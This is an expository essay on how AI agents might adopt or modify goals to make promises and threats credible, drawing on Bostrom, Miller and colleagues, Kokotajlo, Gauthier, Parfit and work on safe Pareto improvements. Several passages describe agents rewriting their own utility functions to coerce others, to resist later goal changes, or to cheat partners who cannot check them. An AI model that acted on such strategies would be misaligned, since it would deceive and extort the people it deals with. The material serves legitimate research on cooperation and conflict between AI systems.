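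The clause protects the agent's earlier goals, but its allies may not welcome it. In this example, the thumbtack maximiser would end up with 5 thumbtacks instead of 30 because its ally refused to give in. The clause also wouldn't protect the partner in the machine deal if a rival bribed the promisor. Suppose the rival offers the promisor 4 to delete its penalty and keep the partner's money. The promisor would get 9 instead of 3 by its original goal, and 6 instead of 3 by its present goals. The change therefore passes both tests, even though the partner gets nothing.

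A clause that let the promisor make any change that was an improvement by its original goal would also let it delete the penalty as soon as the partner had done its part. Miller and colleagues warn that others will trust an AGI less if its past goals have made its current goal easier to change. A thumbtack maximiser, for example, has little reason to rely on an ally's fondness for thumbtacks if the ally's next change could erase it. A clause that allows only changes acceptable under every past and present goal avoids this problem, but each new goal adds another condition. After several deals, the agent might be unable to make a change that its next partner needs.

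An agent may keep little of its original goal even if it rejects every change that would serve that goal badly. Miller and colleagues imagine many AGIs competing so fiercely that any slight disadvantage is fatal. Each can become a more attractive ally by giving up a little more of what it originally wanted. A paperclip maximiser would approve every step, because an AGI that does not survive makes no paperclips. They think it might end up giving paperclips only a small share of the weight in its utility function, though probably never zero.

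### Successors, copies and outsiders

A software agent might not be the same program by the time the machine is due. Bostrom notes that such agents could copy themselves, exchange memories and rebuild their minds, so it might make more sense to identify them by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. Similarly, the partner needs whoever controls the workshop next month to have the adopted goal, whether or not that is the agent it inspected.

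A promisor that minds only its own breaches could give the workshop and the money to a successor without the goal, then shut itself down. Neither would commit a breach, because the successor made no promise and the promisor would no longer exist. A goal that forbids any step the promisor expects to prevent the promise from being kept would rule this out. It would also give the promisor a reason to pass the goal on, at least until it had kept all its existing promises. After that, it could drop the goal without a breach, and the next partner would have to start by inspecting it again.

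Copies create a different problem. If the promisor makes ten copies of itself, the partner still wants only one machine, so the goal might require only that one of them deliver it. Each copy would then prefer that another do the work, and all ten might wait. The goal needs to specify which copy is responsible and which one takes over if that copy fails.

The promisor could also benefit when outsiders try to hurt it. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies and visibly changes its goals so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which gives it more of what it originally wanted. Similarly, a machine-builder that visibly hated breaking its word might provoke a rival into wrecking the machine before delivery. If the builder's new goal didn't require it to rebuild the machine or return the money,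 the sabotage would serve its original goal.

### When the goal changes its meaning

An agent may keep the wording of its goal but come to understand it differently. Bostrom mentions that an agent may have to restate its goal when its basic picture of the world changes. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AGI that wants to get as many souls as possible into heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. The same can happen to a promise. If the partner splits into three programs that disagree about where to send the machine, the builder has to decide what "deliver it to the partner" now means.

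The goal's meaning can also drift in small steps. Suppose the builder will accept a machine 5% less powerful than the last one it accepted. After ten such steps, it would accept a machine with about 60% of the promised power. Goal-content integrity may not prevent this, because the builder protects the goal as it understands it at each step. The partner would be safer if the goal tied each promise to what both parties understood by it when they made it, and required the builder to check every new interpretation against a record of that understanding.

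### The toxin puzzle

If a promisor could resolve to build the machine and then do it, it wouldn't need a new goal that might later disappear. The earlier argument was that the promisor would abandon this resolution once its partner had paid. Philosophers have debated that claim for decades, often using a thought experiment from Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983).

A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by morning, and you may then change your mind about drinking.

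By the afternoon you will have either received the million or missed it, so drinking will only make you ill. If you expect to change your mind for that reason, you don't intend to drink. The contract rules out forcing yourself, such as by hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink, and tricks such as paying a hypnotist to implant the intention.

Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* argues more narrowly that an agent can't intend to do something later if it believes it will have no motivating reason to do it then.

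The promisor with its original goal is in much the same position. It has good reason to intend to build the machine when it asks for payment, but once it has the money, it will have no reason to build. Adopting the new goal solves this problem, because the promisor can then foresee that it will want to keep its word. Kavka notes in passing that promising yourself to drink the toxin could help if you were one of those "strange people" who never release themselves from such promises. Such people already have something like the adopted goal. The billionaire's contract would presumably ban acquiring that trait to win the money, but the partner in the machine deal would welcome it.

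Kavka assumes that the scanner is perfect. Wapner (2024) considers an imperfect one and reports estimates that current lie detection correctly classifies both true and false statements 70% to 80% of the time. At 75%, someone who sincerely says they intend to drink has a 75% chance of getting the million, compared with 25% for someone who lies, so a real intention would still be worth having. But even a perfect reading at midnight doesn't show whether the person will drink the next day. That matters to the partner, who has paid for a machine, but not to the billionaire, who pays only for the intention.

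### Whether it is rational to keep one's word

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that a rational person would drink the toxin. His main example, adapted from Hume, is about two farmers, one who needs help with his harvest next week and one who needs it the week after. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he loses nothing by taking the help and not returning it. But his neighbour can tell whether an assurance is sincere and will help only if it is.

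The first farmer would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but Gauthier argues that he can't plan to do this, because an assurance he planned to break wouldn't be sincere. His best available plan is to give the assurance and honour it, which leaves him better off than harvesting alone. Gauthier therefore judges a way of making decisions by everything it makes possible, including the assurances it allows a person to give, and thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin." On his view, an act is rational if it results from the best way of making decisions, even when another act would now serve the person better.

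Gauthier thinks people should honour an assurance if doing so still leaves them better off than if they had given none, and may break it otherwise. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100, as long as the object is worth more than that to them. But someone who foolishly promises to meet a friend "come what may," forgetting an important interview, may break the promise.

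For the machine-builder, this test works differently from a breach penalty. Suppose the penalty is 5 and, as before, the builder gets 1 if there is no deal.

| Value of building | Value of breach | Builder with a penalty of 5 | Builder using Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Builds | Builds |
| 3 | 50 | Keeps the money | Builds |
| 0.5 | 5 | Builds | Keeps the money |

Gauthier's test protects the partner against large temptations but not against a rise in the price of steel that makes the builder regret the deal.

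In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001), Derek Parfit argues against Gauthier that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to acquire the disposition that led to it. In one case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats no longer work, so he will soon leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug, but Parfit finds it very hard to believe that these acts are rational merely because they result from a useful state of mind.

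In another case, two people are stranded on an island, and one keeps threatening the other in order to enslave him. The victim makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which gives him his best chance of staying free. Then the other, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the person still has reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. Parfit replies with a version in which the disposition had earlier saved the victim's life. Under the revised view, it is still rational for him to refuse, though a past benefit seems a poor reason to die now.

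Parfit objects more directly to Gauthier's account of promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, they might do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break their word. The promise game has the same structure. Measured by the promisor's original goal, the disposition is worth 2 before payment and -2 afterwards.

Gauthier answers that a theory of rationality should not defeat the aims of the people who follow it. Parfit replies that a theory could defeat those aims and still be true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone named Bertie who wears a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would be useful but still untrue. Parfit seems right. Gauthier shows that a promisor gains by being able to keep its word, but it doesn't follow that building the machine after payment serves the promisor's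 original goal better than not building it.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends commitment differently, by contrasting sophisticated and resolute choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and avoids any plan it would abandon. The promisor in the original game reasons this way and so ends with no deal. A resolute chooser adopts the best overall plan and carries it out, even if it would choose differently when considering only the options that remain. In McClennen's view, resolute choosers are rational because they do better by their own standards. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's accounts of how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally carrying it out.

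McClennen's difficulty is explaining what the resolve adds at the moment of action. If the promisor still wants only what it wanted before, it is giving up 5 to get 3. If the resolve has made it care about carrying out the plan, it has in effect adopted a new goal. MacIntosh (2022), replying to Gauthier, takes the second view and argues that an agent can rationally give and honour an assurance only if it revises its aim and comes to care more about keeping promises.

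When the time comes to act, an agent that has adopted such a goal builds because it prefers to, provided its breach penalty is large enough. Parfit's insane man is different, because his acts frustrate aims he still has. The agent's choice is rational if rationality means pursuing what one wants now. But if rationality means doing what makes one's own life go best, and caring about a promise doesn't change what that is, keeping the promise could still be irrational.

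The partner doesn't need to decide whether Gauthier or Parfit is right, but it should care why the promisor would keep its word. A promisor that relies on Gauthier's theory might be persuaded by Parfit's arguments after the partner has paid, while one that wants to keep its word can accept all of those arguments and still build the machine.

### Choosing a policy instead of a goal

Miller and colleagues ask why an agent would ever need to change its goals, since it could keep its old goal and act as if it had the new one whenever that served the old goal better. They answer that sometimes the change itself brings the benefit. In their example, a villain with a scanner will shoot the agent unless its utility function changes, so changing only its behavior wouldn't satisfy him.

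Most partners want a machine and ask about goals only to predict whether they will get it. Bostrom makes a related point about agents that follow evidential decision theory, under which an act is good if learning that one had done it would be good news. Such an agent might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere and that its own choices are evidence of theirs. It could then adopt a final goal of helping them, since this would be evidence that they were doing the same. Bostrom adds that it might get an equivalent result by choosing at each moment "to act as if one had those final goals."

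This doesn't apply directly to the machine deal. In Bostrom's example, each helpful act is good news about agents whose behaviour is still unknown. In the machine deal, the builder already knows that the partner has paid when it decides whether to deliver. Delivering the machine would give no further good news about the partner's behaviour, so an evidential builder that considers only the present choice keeps the money.

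A builder that chooses whole policies would deliver, because it would pick the policy that leads to the best result if the partner can predict it. A policy of delivering leads to 3, and a policy of keeping the money leads to no deal and 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a theory of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). One of their examples, which goes back to Parfit, is a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver will take him to town only if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce payment, but she can predict with 99% accuracy whether he will pay. An agent that follows functional decision theory pays even once it is in town. It chooses as if it were deciding how its decision procedure works, because the driver's prediction depended on that procedure.

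Critics can object, as Parfit does to Gauthier, that the traveller gains nothing by paying once he is in town. Defenders of paying can reply that travellers who reason that way die in the desert. The two sides again disagree about whether to assess the single act or the way of choosing that led to it.

A policy-based agent has no new goal that it could lose, so a virus that restored its old utility function would change nothing. (A virus could still change how it makes decisions.) But a partner that inspects such an agent for a breach penalty will find none, and may refuse a deal that the agent would have honoured. What the partner needs to verify depends on why the builder would deliver:

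| Why the builder delivers | What the partner must verify | When the builder keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| It has a breach penalty | The penalty exceeds the gain from breach and will last until delivery | The gain exceeds the penalty, or the penalty disappears |
| It follows Gauthier's test | Its assurance is sincere, and delivery will leave it better off than no deal | Delivery becomes worse than no deal |
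| It is resolute | It has really adopted the plan and tends to carry out its plans | Its resolve fails |
| It chooses whole policies | It reasons this way and thinks the partner can predict what it will do | It thinks the partner would have paid anyway |

The case in the last row could be dangerous for a trusting partner. If the partner pays unless it foresees a breach, keeping the money is the better policy whenever the partner would foresee the breach less than half the time. The same is true for a mimic. A policy-based builder would therefore deliver to perceptive partners and cheat the others. Gauthier's farmer might do the same, since he needs to be sincere only with neighbours who would notice if he weren't. A builder with an adopted goal made this calculation once, when it decided whether to change its goal, and now delivers even to a partner that paid without checking.

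## Threats, hard bargaining and other costs

A builder that delivers even to a partner who never checked is safe to deal with. But an agent that can make itself want to keep promises can also make itself want to carry out threats. Suppose the machine-builder threatens to wreck a neighbour's workshop unless the neighbour hands over 2. The table shows what each of them gains or loses compared with what they would have if there were no threat.

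| Outcome | Builder | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour pays | 2 | −2 |
| Neighbour refuses, builder does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour refuses, builder wrecks the workshop | −1 | −5 |

The builder's original goal would lead it to do nothing if the neighbour refused, so the neighbour can ignore the threat. If the builder visibly adopts the goal of carrying out its threats, with a penalty of 3 for failing to, then doing nothing is worth −3 to it and wrecking the workshop is worth −1, so it would wreck the workshop. The neighbour sees this and pays 2 to avoid losing 5. Any penalty above 1 would make the threat credible.

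The calculation for a threat is the same as for a promise, but the results are worse. The machine deal raises the two sides' total payoff from 2 to 6, while the threat only moves 2 from one side to the other. If the partner in the machine deal misreads the promisor's goal and refuses, both are left with no deal, whereas the same mistake by the builder's neighbour leads to a combined loss of 6. A successful threat also requires little of the builder, who then has nothing to carry out.

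The same method can serve as a defence. Omohundro's vengeful agent might deter a neighbour from robbing it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in the 1980s that human emotions can guarantee both threats and promises. An angry person may punish someone even if he harms himself by doing so, and an affectionate or grateful person may return a favour when he has nothing more to gain.

Blackmail requires both kinds of guarantee. As Miller and colleagues point out, the victim must believe that the blackmailer will do harm if the victim refuses and won't if the victim pays. A victim who expects the harm either way has no reason to pay.

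### Holding out for $80

Agents can also use adopted goals to get more out of a deal that both want. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. One of them gives itself an enormous penalty for accepting less than $80. The other sees this and settles for $20, since the alternative is nothing. The penalty has to be large because if it were worth only $30, the agent would refuse $20 but accept $31.

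Suppose that two agents without such a goal would split the money equally. The table shows what each gets.

| | Other agent is flexible | Other agent insists on $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is flexible | $50, $50 | $20, $80 |
| Agent insists on $80 | $80, $20 | $0, $0 |

An agent does best to insist on the larger share if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists. If both choose without seeing the other's choice, and neither has a special claim to the larger share, then in the balanced outcome each insists 60% of the time. This means that 36% of the time both insist and get nothing. Each gets $32 on average, which is less than they would get if neither could change its goals.

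### The race to commit first

An agent that sees the other's goal before choosing its own will settle for $20, so each has a reason to go first. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that this race to commit could lead agents into disaster. His concern is with agents that consider only the expected consequences of their choices, and not how those choices came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves unless they fear for their reputation. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

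Whether an agent goes first depends on which commitments it has learned about when it makes its own, not necessarily on when it acts. If two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, neither has a chance to yield. Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same.

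Even agents that only want to resist bullying can end up in this position. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define a fair demand differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they go to war.

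He gives no figures, but the two standards can clash even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of energy. A can use all of it, B can use only 50 units, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two-thirds of 100 and B two-thirds of 50, or about 67 and 33. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they demand about 117 units in total, and each regards the other as the bully.

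One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race to commit first pushes them to act before they have thought enough to choose well. Both agents would benefit from learning more first, but each would gain by committing a little sooner than the other. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI may be able to commit itself by altering its code, that others may find its commitments easier to believe, and that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. He adds that people behave worse where no government restrains them. Still, he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

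The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a more specific danger in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because verification takes time, both demands are binding before either AI learns what the other has done. An AI could avoid this by committing to demand 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment, but it may leave out this exception for fear that the other will exploit it by demanding more.

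A compulsory delay before commitments became binding would let agents withdraw incompatible demands, but it could also start a new contest over who withdraws. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that an agent resist influence by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed solution might stop a slight overlap between the two demands from causing a disaster. That would still be valuable, because demands totaling 117 units of energy when only 100 are available are a small disagreement compared with a war.

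### When both sides hire aggressive managers

Adopted goals can hurt both sides even when nobody makes a threat. In the earlier example of two firms, one owner gained by hiring a manager who valued sales as well as profit. If both owners do this, both end up worse off than if neither had.

Let A be the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of making a unit, and suppose that each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1. If both managers care only about profit, each firm makes A/3 units and earns A²/9. A manager who also values each sale at s acts as if units cost s less to make. If the rival's manager values each sale at t, the first firm makes (A + 2s − t)/3 units and earns (A − s − t)/3 on each. Its profit is therefore

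(A − s − t)(A + 2s − t)/9.

This is highest when s = (A − t)/4. The rival's owner reasons the same way, so both bonuses end up at A/5. Each firm makes 2A/5 units and earns A/5 on each, for a profit of 2A²/25, which is 28% less than A²/9.

The table uses A = 12, as in the earlier example, and shows one owner's profit when each owner chooses either no bonus or a bonus of 2.4 (A/5).

| | Rival's manager has no bonus | Rival's manager has a bonus |
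|---|---|---|
| Own manager has no bonus | 16 | 10.2 |
| Own manager has a bonus | 17.9 | 11.5 |

Each owner does better with the bonus whatever the rival does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Fershtman and colleagues showed that delegates can also support cooperation, but these bonuses reward sales regardless of how the rival behaves. The owners lose, but customers benefit because the price falls from 4 to 2.4. Outsiders don't benefit from every such contest. If two armies appointed commanders who valued conquest for its own sake, the people caught between them would gain nothing.

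### The cost of being unable to lie

An agent that wants others to trust it might make itself unable to lie, as well as honouring its commitments. Miller and colleagues give an example where this backfires. An AGI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AGI will find out which. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if he is unsure. Suppose the AGI loses nothing if the castle is left alone, 10 if it is destroyed, and 2 if the fields are raided.

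| | Castle is strong | Castle is weak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI can lie | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AGI can't lie | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its statements and always raids the fields. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true. The attacker can then infer from silence that the castle is weak, so silence no longer protects the AGI, even though it may still say nothing. Economists call this process unravelling.

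An honest AGI would do better than one that could lie if losing the castle lowered its payoff by 3 instead of 10. The honest AGI would then lose 1.5 on average.

A goal of honouring commitments can keep the AGI from hiding that a castle is weak, even though it doesn't forbid lying about it. The attacker could ask the AGI to promise to pay 20 if the castle turned out to be weak. If the castle were strong, the AGI could safely promise this because it would never have to pay. If the castle were weak, the AGI would refuse, because it would lose more by keeping the promise than by losing the castle, and its refusal would reveal the weakness. A goal that excludes promises made under threat would prevent this, since the AGI could then make the promise in either case without being bound by it.

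### How competition could change every agent's goals

Agents may also lose much of what they originally wanted while competing to be trusted. Miller and colleagues argue that fierce competition would leave a paperclip maximiser caring little about paperclips. Their argument assumes that even slight disadvantages are fatal and that the AGIs need the same limited resources to survive, have the same technology, and fail to coordinate to reduce the competition.

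Miller and colleagues illustrate the pressure with a classroom example about a starving city. A wizard offers to free 70% of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who injure themselves the most. If mild injuries were enough to be chosen, some of the people left out would injure themselves a little more to take a place. So nearly everyone either accepts death or injures themselves almost to the point of death. The wizard still saves only 70%, and the injuries they inflicted on themselves to compete cancel almost all the benefit of being saved.

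An AGI that gives 51% of the weight in its utility function to treating allies well is a more attractive ally than one that gives 50%. Its rivals then have to match it. Once they do, none is more attractive than the others, but all of them care less about their original goals.

This argument applies better to sharing an ally's aims than to a breach penalty, which restricts an agent only where it has made a promise. A paperclip maximiser could have an enormous penalty for breaking promises and still devote all its spare resources to paperclips.

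The condition that AGIs don't coordinate is also hard to meet, since they are changing their goals in order to cooperate. Miller and colleagues accept that AGIs might agree to limit how much of their original goals they give up, but think the limit could fail because an AGI might exceed it in a way that only one favoured neighbour could see. They also think the survivors might not all end up alike. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a mixture of the two can persist, as in the division of $100.

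Miller and colleagues present their paper as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent could have almost any combination of final goal and level of intelligence. They argue that a more intelligent AGI would understand game theory better and so see more reasons to change its goals, which would make its goals depend on its intelligence. The title of the January 2020 preprint challenged the thesis as a whole, though the text was more careful. The published version limits the challenge to what they call the strong form, in which any such combination is possible in any environment. In the weak form, each combination need only be possible in some environment.

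The narrower claim is better, since an AGI with no rivals would have no such reason to change its goals, however intelligent it became. Even among rivals, the argument gives an intelligent agent a reason to change its goals but doesn't rule out one that keeps them and perhaps does worse as a result.

### Refusing to give in to blackmail

The neighbour with the workshop could protect itself by visibly adopting a goal that penalises giving in. It loses 2 by paying and 5 by refusing, so a penalty above 3 would make it refuse. If the builder saw this before adopting the goal of carrying out its threats, it would gain nothing by adopting that goal. But if the builder already had the goal, the neighbour would refuse, the builder would wreck the workshop, and both would lose. So this defence also works best for the side that adopts its goal first.

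The neighbour must also decide what counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but one that asks for $50 seems reasonable. So does a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays. A goal of refusing every conditional demand would rule out ordinary trade. It would also stop an agent from paying some of its enemies to become allies, which it might want to do.

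One possible test for bullying is whether the other side threatens to leave the agent worse off than if the two had never met. This separates the barista from someone who threatens to wreck a workshop, but it permits the demand for $80, because walking away only leaves the agent without a deal. Another test is whether carrying out the threat would hurt the side making it. A barista saves a coffee by refusing to serve someone who hasn't paid, while the agent that insists on $80 gives up $20 by walking away. But a victim who refuses an unfair offer can also hurt itself, so an agent that used this test might punish others for resisting bullies.

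A threat can work even if it is very unlikely to be real. In Pascal's mugging, someone demands a small payment and threatens astronomical harm if the victim refuses. Suppose the victim thinks there is only one chance in a trillion that the threat is real, but the harm would be 10 trillion units. The expected loss from refusing is 10 units, so a victim that only compares expected losses would pay up to that much. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could discourage such demands by visibly valuing revenge against anyone who makes them, or by ceasing to care about improbable harms that others use to extort it. The exception has to be narrow, because an agent that ignored every improbable harm would also neglect real dangers such as asteroids.

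### Diverting a threat to something harmless

An agent can also accept that it will face threats and try to make them less destructive. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed that the agent adopt a surrogate goal, a concern for something that doesn't matter to its original goal, in the hope that others will threaten the surrogate instead.

Suppose the neighbour comes to hate a green roof as much as losing its workshop. The builder can now threaten to paint the roof green, which would cost the builder 0.9 instead of 1. If the neighbour pays nine times out of ten under either threat, the averages are as follows.

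| Threat | Builder's average | Neighbour's average, by its original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck the workshop | 1.70 | −2.30 |
| Paint the roof green | 1.71 | −1.80 |

The builder slightly prefers to threaten the roof. The neighbour pays as often as before, but when it refuses, it gets a green roof instead of a ruined workshop. This is less wasteful than the earlier story in which enemies made green paperclips to hurt an agent that secretly benefited from them, because here the builder benefits a little too.

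The neighbour has to care about the threat to the roof about as much as it would about a threat to the workshop. If it cared too little, it would refuse more often, and the builder would go back to threatening the workshop. If it cared too much, it would pay more often and attract more threats. If painting the roof cost the builder almost nothing, the builder might also make threats that it would otherwise have thought too expensive.

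A surrogate goal must also be real, visible and lasting, or the neighbour could pretend to hate green roofs and then refuse every demand. Timing matters too. If the neighbour adopts the surrogate before deciding how firmly to resist demands, it will care about the roof when it decides. If it sets its policy first, knowing that it will adopt the surrogate later, refusing will seem to risk little, and it may resist too often. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

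### Making conflict less costly for everyone

If both sides can commit together, they can make their conflict less damaging without first agreeing on who should get what. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country acting alone always does worse by staying unarmed, so by default both raise armies.

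| | Other country demands | Other country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries have armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. If neither has an army and both demand it, there is no war and each gets 1. The other three outcomes are worth the same whether both countries have armies or neither does.

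The countries can therefore tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to act as if two competing demands were still worth −3. The representatives now face the same game as before, so they should make the same choices. If both would have demanded the desert before, both still do, but each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each country does at least as well as before, whatever the representatives choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

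In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. If both play this way, each country averages 0.75 by default, with war in one case out of sixteen, and 1 with the new instructions. The countries don't need to know these odds to see that they will benefit.

Each country's instructions must depend on the other's, because a country that kept its army while the other disarmed would get 5 and leave the other with −5. The method also assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another in every case, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

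This second assumption is why the representatives must keep acting as if disagreement were terrible. Suppose that in the division of $100, whenever both agents insist on $80, they fall back on $20 each and give up the other $60. If they still insist 60% of the time, each agent's average rises from $32 to $39.20. But if they take the fallback into account when deciding what to demand, insisting is never worse than being flexible and is sometimes better. Both will then always insist, and each will get only $20.

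*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games (2024)* develops a version of this idea called renegotiation, in which programs keep their original demands but switch to a better outcome if those demands clash. For example, two AIs might agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper proves that each agent will choose to take part, under certain assumptions about what agents believe. Those assumptions matter because an agent may refuse if it expects others to demand more once conflict is less harmful. Agents may also favour different improvements, and would then have to bargain over which one to adopt.

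Sometimes agents can't make conflict harmless without changing how they would play. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Two players get −9 each if neither swerves and 3 each if both do. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players agree to make a symbolic choice first and let it determine what they really do. Using payments between them and an extra move that one player would never normally use, they can replace each payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5.

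| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither swerves | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only one swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every difference between payoffs is half as large as before, so the players have the same reasons for each choice. Nobody is worse off in any outcome, though a collision still hurts. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements substantially larger and more common. But the players must still commit to the new arrangement before they play, so it can't replace the ability to commit.

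### Whether promises are easier to verify than threats

If agents could prove their promises but not their threats, they would have less need for these defences. Leskelä thinks something like this may be true. Complex agents may be able to verify each other's intentions only through a process that uses a lot of resources and requires both sides to cooperate. A partner that wants a machine has good reason to take part, but the target of a threat does not. A kidnapper can't make a legally enforceable contract to kill his hostages. Similarly, agents that shared an arbitrator could instruct it not to certify extortion.

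The goal of honouring commitments might also favour promises over threats, if it lets the other party release the agent from a commitment, as the recipient of a promise can. Anyone facing a threat would release the agent at once, so the agent would need an additional goal to make its threats credible. Others could refuse to deal with agents that had such a goal.

Leskelä notes that simple automatic devices, though too crude for most contracts, are well suited to destructive threats. A target can't always avoid learning of a threat. An agent that publishes its code to attract partners also shows everyone its other goals, and a partner that inspects the code for a breach penalty may also find a desire for revenge. Refusing to look gives no protection against a threatener that has already committed itself and will act whether or not the target looks.

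*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes commitment as a tool for both coercion and cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes a similar point about agents that can read each other's decision procedures. This transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but it also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

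Ransomware shows why it is hard to separate threats from promises. Suppose a hacker has locked data worth 10 to the victim and demands 6 to unlock it. If the victim thinks there is only an even chance that the hacker will unlock the data after payment, paying is worth 5 and costs 6, so the victim refuses. The hacker doesn't need to prove the threat, because leaving the data locked takes no effort. The victim doubts only the promise to unlock it. If the hacker visibly adopts the goal of keeping that promise, the victim will pay, and will have good reason to help check that the goal is real. Better verification of promises would therefore make this kind of extortion more profitable, even if nobody could verify a threat.
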